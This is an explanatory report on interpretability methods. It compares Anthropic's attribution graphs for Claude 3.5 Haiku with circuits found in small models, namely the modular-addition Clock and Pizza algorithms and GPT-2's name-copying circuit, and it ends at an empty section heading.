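# Attribution graphs of production language models compared with circuits from small models

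## What circuits and attribution graphs are

A circuit is a set of parts inside a neural network, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or repeating a name. Researchers look for circuits to describe the computations of trained networks in terms that people can follow, a project called mechanistic interpretability. An attribution graph is a newer kind of description that covers one output on one prompt. Its numbers measure how strongly the active parts of the network raised or lowered one another and the output.

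Much of the early work on circuits used small language models or toy models, which are small networks trained on one artificial task. Several of the circuits it found were compact enough to summarize as a single algorithm for each task. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, meaning one deployed to users. These graphs showed many partial computations running in parallel. This difference may come from the models, since the production model is far larger and was trained on far more varied text, but it may also come from the methods, since circuits and attribution graphs measure different things.

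### Inside a transformer

All the language models in this report are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the resulting vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce a sentence, the model repeats this procedure for each new token.

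A layer adds to the vector at each position and never overwrites it. If $x$ is the vector at one position on entering a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

$$m = x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = m + \text{MLP}(m)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which also take input from earlier positions. MLP stands for "multi-layer perceptron", the layer's other component. Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers before it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights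 of a later one therefore gives a "virtual weight" between them, however many layers lie in between.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two parts. The query-key (QK) part computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier positions that sum to one. The output-value (OV) part determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. The QK part includes a nonlinear step, but once the attention pattern is fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. Attribution graphs depend on this linearity for their construction.

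MLP layers process each position separately. Each layer consists of many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the product to the stream.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they activate on several apparently unrelated kinds of input. The standard explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks trained to compress 20 artificial input quantities into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When most of the inputs were nonzero most of the time,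 the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the inputs were usually zero, it stored more than five, along directions that were not quite perpendicular. The overlap between directions causes interference, but inputs that rarely occur together rarely interfere, and the ReLU at the output removes some of the interference that remains.

The attribution graphs of 2025 were based on the reasoning that if superposition is widespread, neurons are the wrong units and researchers need to extract better ones. That reasoning has since been challenged. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that architectural problems and weak tools, rather than superposition, explain the best-known polysemantic neurons, those of the image model InceptionV1. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what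 neurons contribute to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly examined what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found most neurons describable, though they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic. The dispute is about the choice of units and doesn't affect the rest of the procedure, since researchers can also build attribution graphs from raw neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have built a tracing method that uses them.

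### One word for two objects

In the older and still common usage, a circuit explains how a model performs a particular task. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual definition of the aim, which is to find a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for most of its behaviour on that task. The nodes of the subgraph are typically attention heads, neurons or whole MLP layers. Researchers write many prompts that exercise the task and look for the components that matter across all of them. Their main tool is activation patching, in which they run the model on one prompt, replace the output of one component with its value from a different prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. They leave components that make no difference out of the circuit.

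An attribution graph describes why a model gave one particular output to one particular prompt. Its nodes are features, learned units that are active on few inputs and often stand for a recognisable concept. Changing a word in the prompt changes the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who set out Anthropic's method in *Circuit Tracing*, also use the word "circuit" for mechanisms they find in such graphs. They concede that the graphs are valid only locally and fall short of the field's goal, a set of interpretable units whose connections hold for every input.

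The most common nodes in the circuits of small language models are attention heads, whose effects attribution graphs represent in the edges instead. A circuit of a dozen heads and a graph of several hundred features could therefore describe the same computation, so the number of parts is weak evidence of which model is more complicated.

### Learning replacement units for the MLP layers

Before 2024 the usual way to obtain features was the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few learned features. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to circuit analysis because a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection varies from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues instead used transcoders, which imitate the MLP layer itself.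 A transcoder receives the same input as the layer and learns to produce the same output, using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines how active it becomes, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The direct effect of an early feature on a later one at the same position is then the early feature's activation, which depends on the prompt, multiplied by a weight that is the same on every prompt, the dot product of the early feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector.

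Ameisen and colleagues extended the design to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The number before this step is the feature's pre-activation. The reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and at all earlier ones:

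$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder matrices to make a sum of two terms small. With $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output and $N$ for the number of features per layer, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^\ell \| \cdot a_i^\ell\right)$$

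The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors, and the right-hand term penalises feature activity. Because tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, a strongly active feature is penalised about as much as a very strongly active one, so the right-hand term approximately counts the active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each active feature, and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off as activity increases.

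Cross-layer decoders are used to shorten the graphs. In many models, later layers repeat and amplify the outputs of earlier ones, so ordinary transcoders, which are trained one per layer, produce long chains of nearly identical features. A single feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain, but the resulting replacement model has a different causal structure from the original network.

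### The local replacement model

Swapping every MLP layer for its CLT reconstruction gives a replacement model. It runs like the original, but small reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer, so its output often differs. To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds two corrections that apply only to that prompt.

They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed at those values. The denominators are the numbers a transformer divides the residual stream by before each layer to control its scale. With both fixed, the only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' thresholds.

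They also compute the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction for every layer and token position, and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the graph as error nodes. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, and nobody can tell what it represents.

The resulting model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are the right ones.

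### Nodes, edges and one feature worked through

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the graph with a made-up organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this output has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ has the weight

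$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two nodes in the local replacement model. For two features, that weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

Each term in the sum is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, after the matrix $J_\ell$ maps that vector forward to the target's layer. $J_\ell$ sums all the paths between the two positions through residual connections and the OV parts of attention heads, weighted by the frozen attention patterns. Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so the embedding or error vector itself replaces the product of activation and decoder vector.

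All of this is linear, so a feature's pre-activation equals the sum of its incoming edges. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives two reasons for decomposing the pre-activation instead of the activation. The pre-activation splits exactly into its sources, and it remains informative when the feature is below its threshold and therefore inactive.

Suppose a feature at the last position of the acronym prompt raises the probability of continuing with "DA" and has only three incoming edges and a threshold of 1.0. These numbers are invented, and a feature in an actual graph has many more inputs.

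| Source | Activation | Linear weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "put a D first" | 5.0 | 0.4 | +2.0 |
| Feature for "put an A second" | 3.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.6 |
| **Pre-activation (sum)** | | | **2.9** |

The sum of 2.9 is above the threshold, so the target feature is active at 2.9. The table also lets us predict how the target would respond to changes in the "D" feature. If the activation of "D" fell to 2.5, its edge would shrink to +1.0 and the target's activation would drop to 1.9. If "D" were inactive, the sum would be 0.9, which is below the threshold, so the target would be inactive too. The edge from "A", at +1.5, would exceed the threshold by itself, but the error node's −0.6 brings the sum below it.

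A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that computes gradients during training, gives all the edges into one node. The computation required grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm on other models, limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

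### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To cut it down, Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between every pair of nodes is

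$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The powers of $A$ represent paths of one step, two steps and so on. The pruning procedure keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The authors used their judgement to set the thresholds by hand so that graphs stay readable. For another acronym prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a more generous one left 236.

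Researchers then label each feature by hand, based on the texts on which it is active and the output tokens it promotes, and merge related features into supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Researchers group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this output and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough for all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. The simplified diagrams in most published findings are graphs of supernodes, so they reflect researchers' choices as well as the model's activity.

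In the simplified graph for "DAG", the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for putting that word's initial in the right position in the acronym, and these features feed into the output. The word "National" has hardly any influence. "Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" suggests that this may be because the word acts mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention patterns leaves out.

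### Testing a graph by intervention

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the mechanism the original model uses, beyond matching its output. For example, a machine that returns 4 when given 2 and 2 could be adding or multiplying. Changing one input to 3 would show which, since addition gives 5 and multiplication gives 6. Similarly, a local replacement model matches the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, but it may compute that output by a different mechanism.

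Researchers intervene on the original model by changing an internal activation, then observe the effect on later activations and the output. To suppress a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activations of its features by a negative number, often −1, compute the resulting MLP outputs, and hold those outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers. The model then runs normally from the end of that range, except that its attention patterns stay fixed. Setting a feature to zero tends to have too little effect on the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the researchers often need negative values.

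The results on the acronym prompt agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for any one of the three words also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "DA".

Some such agreements are weak evidence. Suppose a graph implies that feature A excites feature B, that B excites C, and that C raises the probability of a token. With attention frozen, A's effect on B follows almost automatically, because it is the same linear product of decoder and encoder that produced the edge. The responses of C and the token are more informative. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper with case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which are simple to interpret and free of this circularity. They also fixed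 their labels and supernodes before measuring any intervention's effects, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results.

Intervening on a supernode is a coarse test. It can confirm that a group of features matters and that its effect goes in the expected direction, but it does not check the many individual edge weights in the graph.

### The two models that Anthropic traced

Anthropic's two papers of 27 March 2025 study two language models. The smaller, 18L, is an 18-layer research model that Anthropic trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for it in several sizes, from 300,000 to 10 million features in total across all layers. With the largest transcoder, an average of 88 features are active on each token.

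Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight production model when the papers appeared. Its transcoders range from 300,000 to 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues used the largest, which has an average of 235 features active per token and was trained on text from the assistant stage as well as ordinary text.

Training transcoders of this kind takes a lot of computing, but other groups can do it. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor to train a 2-million-feature transcoder on the 2-billion-parameter version, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. The open-source program circuit-tracer now computes attribution graphs for public models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which takes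 images as well as text, using the simpler one-per-layer transcoders.

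## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

The standard example of a clean circuit comes from a toy model that performs modular addition, in which counting restarts from zero at a fixed number called the modulus. Clock time has a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113 and worked out from its weights how it computes the answer.

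### The model and its delayed success

The input is three tokens: a number $a$, a number $b$ and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the model outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, since each number is a separate token and the model learns all the embeddings during training.

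Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours solutions with small weights. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

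### Adding angles

The trained model places each number on a circle and adds angles. It does this at several frequencies. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle $k$ times. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding converts $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of their angles, $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$.
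2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of $c$, which is $C = w_k c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

4. The output weights also add up the results for all the frequencies, so the logit for $c$ is approximately $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, with a constant $\alpha_k$ for each frequency.

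The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. This step needs no further nonlinearity, because $\cos C$ and $\sin C$ are fixed numbers for each candidate and can be stored as weights.

For 9 + 5 with a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, each hour is 30°. 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2.

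Attention can do some of the multiplication that step 2 requires. A head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight, and in this model both vary sinusoidally with the input numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads form such products, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they would show such a product only as a fixed edge weight.

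### Why the model uses several frequencies

With one circle, wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well. In the clock example, 1 and 3 each score 0.87 against 1 for the correct answer, 2. Adding a circle of frequency 5, on which each hour is 150°, separates them:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | **2** |
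| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The problem is worse with a modulus of 113, where the points on the circle are only about 3° apart. The trained model used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both, but frequency 52 gives it a negative score.

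### The evidence for the circuit

A network could reach 100% accuracy in other ways, so Nanda and colleagues checked the weights and activations directly. They used a Fourier transform to split the embeddings into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible with this modulus had appreciable strength, and later parts of the model used five of those. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing these patterns leaves a remainder less than 0.55% the size of the original weights.

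Individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency captures more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss (a measure of the model's error) by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

They also removed frequencies from the logits. The loss increased greatly when they removed any one of the five, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five, apparently because the rest was noise. In another test, they removed from the MLP activations the ten directions that the output weights use. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

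Such removals also showed what happens before test accuracy jumps. The model memorises the training sums by about epoch 1,400. The angle-adding circuit then grows gradually alongside the memorised answers until about epoch 9,400, while test accuracy stays low. Weight decay then removes the memorised answers.

Four more models, trained from different random starting weights, also learned to add angles but used different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same idea to modular multiplication, which it learns by converting it into addition of exponents. Language models also have periodic representations of numbers.

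### A rival algorithm

Nanda and colleagues described the network as solving the task with a single circuit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that very similar networks can solve it differently. They used the name "Clock" for the algorithm described above. They also trained networks with a modulus of 59 and constant attention weights, so the heads could not multiply. These networks still reached 100% accuracy, using an algorithm the researchers named the "Pizza".

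The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand brackets give a direction at half the summed angle, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer. For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies at 210°. Twice that is 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. If the cosine in front is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the circle, but doubling turns the extra 180° into a full turn, so the answer is the same.

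ReLU neurons can do the doubling because they can compute absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a fuller account, in which many neurons share a frequency but have different phases, so their waves peak at different points. The sum of their outputs approximates an integral that is exactly proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

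The resulting logit differs from the Clock's by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so it is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the 12-hour clock, this happens for 9 and 3, 10 and 4, and 8 and 2. Their sums have different answers, but the midpoint can't distinguish them because the centre has no direction. A prime modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still give weak signals.

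Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. Their measure, "distance irrelevance", runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the correct answer's logit does not depend on $a-b$. A typical network with constant attention scored 0.17, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.85. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

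A good fit to one formula is weak evidence unless researchers also try the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the waves used to describe the Clock still explained 81% of the variation. Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of the variation in their model's logits with the Clock formula. Compared with 81%, that result favours the Clock but does not by itself rule out some mixture of the two.

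### Copies, mixtures and chance

A network that uses the Pizza algorithm needs several copies of it, because each copy handles some pairs of numbers poorly. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, whose weak pairs differ. It also had three weaker circles that placed numbers opposite each other on the main circles close together, but these contributed little to the answers. A network that uses one algorithm can therefore consist of several partial computations that run in parallel and correct one another's errors.

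Zhong and colleagues varied the attention weights continuously from constant to ordinary to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. The Pizza algorithm dominated near constant attention and the Clock near ordinary attention, with a sharp transition between them. The transition was closer to ordinary attention in wider networks. At a width of 1,024, they obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention after several tries. They suggest that networks near the transition may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

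Many successful networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later study. Nanda and colleagues found some version of angle addition in every generalising network they trained with weight decay. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the test for circularity was strict and a network that failed it could still have used waves.

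This variation does not always occur. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, which is on the Clock side, regardless of the random start or learning rule. Small differences in how training is run can matter more for whether a network generalises at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) found that changing the hardware, or just the order in which it adds numbers, could decide whether a particular run grokked, though the overall share of runs that grokked did not detectably change.

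Random initialization also determines which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which grow in parallel during training. The frequency with the largest initial strength and the most closely matched input and output phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron.

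The same analysis explains how imperfect neurons produce a reliable sum. Each neuron's output favours the correct answer but also contains unwanted waves. In a wide network, the phases of neurons at the same frequency spread evenly round the circle, so most of these waves cancel when the outputs are added. The researchers proved that, under idealised conditions, false peaks remain at $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the peak at $a+b$.

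### One description for the variants

Since 2025, researchers have looked for a description that covers all these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, base theirs on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are evenly spaced, as are those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, and only 10 is in both sets.

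The theorem in this form requires a modulus that splits into factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. 113 is prime, but the network can do something similar. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart have almost the same angle, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. A neuron that responds to one stretch of the circle therefore responds to a set of numbers spaced 8 apart, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Other frequencies give sets with other spacings, and the correct answer is the number that the sets have in common.

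McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in their trained networks followed this pattern, both in Clock and Pizza transformers and in networks without attention. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets. The agreement is at a high level of abstraction, though. They compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that the Clock and the Pizza may compute parts of the algorithm differently.

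Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two are the same even at a lower level. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In networks with ordinary attention, these inputs formed the filled disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle that the Clock would produce. They also formed a disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not arise in practice.

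In their own repeat of the measurements by Zhong and colleagues, networks with ordinary and constant attention overlapped but still differed statistically. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks combine the disc pattern with the multiplied waves of the Clock. Attention thus seems to contribute some multiplication, but too little to produce a pure Clock, so the two designs seem to differ in degree.

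Even modular addition is not fully understood. A network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs learns every available frequency, but adding trainable embeddings or another layer cuts the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but do not know why it happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

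## Name copying and year comparison in GPT-2 small

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model learns many behaviours from ordinary text, so researchers have to choose one behaviour and separate the parts of the model responsible for it from the rest. They have often used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Its circuits for copying a name and for completing a range of years are among the best studied in any language model.

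### Induction heads

Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, these heads raise the logit of "Lovelace". Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021. It requires two heads in different layers, because nothing in the embedding of "Lovelace" indicates that "Ada" came before it.

A head's QK part compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones, and its OV part copies a third vector, the value, mainly from the positions that match best. In this example there are three steps:

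1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends to the token before and adds information about "Ada" to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the key at "Lovelace", which now contains that information, so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position, which raises its logit.

Attribution graphs do not explain the match in step 2, since they hold attention patterns fixed.

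The two heads can also continue sequences that never occurred in training. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (numbered by layer, then head, from zero) attended most strongly to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and they raised that token's logit.

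### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues mainly studied indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

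A simple algorithm solves the task. It lists the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that roughly carry out these steps and sorted them into seven classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
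| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
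| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Have little effect normally, but help to produce "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads have an unusual role here. Their output indicates to the S-inhibition heads that "John" is a repeat and where the name first appeared, rather than serving to predict another "went" after the second "John".

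Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching. This technique restricts a change to chosen routes through the model, whereas activation patching affects everything downstream of a component. For each sentence, the researchers made a counterpart with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's contribution to a chosen target with its contribution from the counterpart. They froze the other attention heads, so the change could reach the target only directly or through MLPs. If the gap between the two names' logits fell sharply, the route was important.

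This procedure identified the three name movers when the target was the output logits. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers applied their output-value weights to the representations of many names. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Targeting the name movers' queries then led to the S-inhibition heads. Targeting the values of those heads led to duplicate-token and induction heads, and targeting the keys of the induction heads led to the previous-token heads.

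The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by indicating the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, which means the model favoured "John". The circuit therefore relies mainly on the name's position in the sentence.

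### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template, a method called mean ablation. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The researchers left the MLPs running normally and did not explain what the MLPs do, although the model cannot perform the task without them.

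The faithfulness test compares the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. The circuit's average was 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model had two separate circuits for a task and either was sufficient, one of them alone would pass the faithfulness test. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit and the model, and measures

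$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This difference should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but when the researchers searched for the worst cases, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. They could not explain these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

The minimality test checks whether each head matters under at least some conditions. For each head $v$, the researchers looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ along with $K$ gave a clearly different result from removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

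A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full one, but removing heads at random showed that it was much less complete. The extra heads are in the circuit mainly because of their effect when other heads are removed.

### Backup and negative heads

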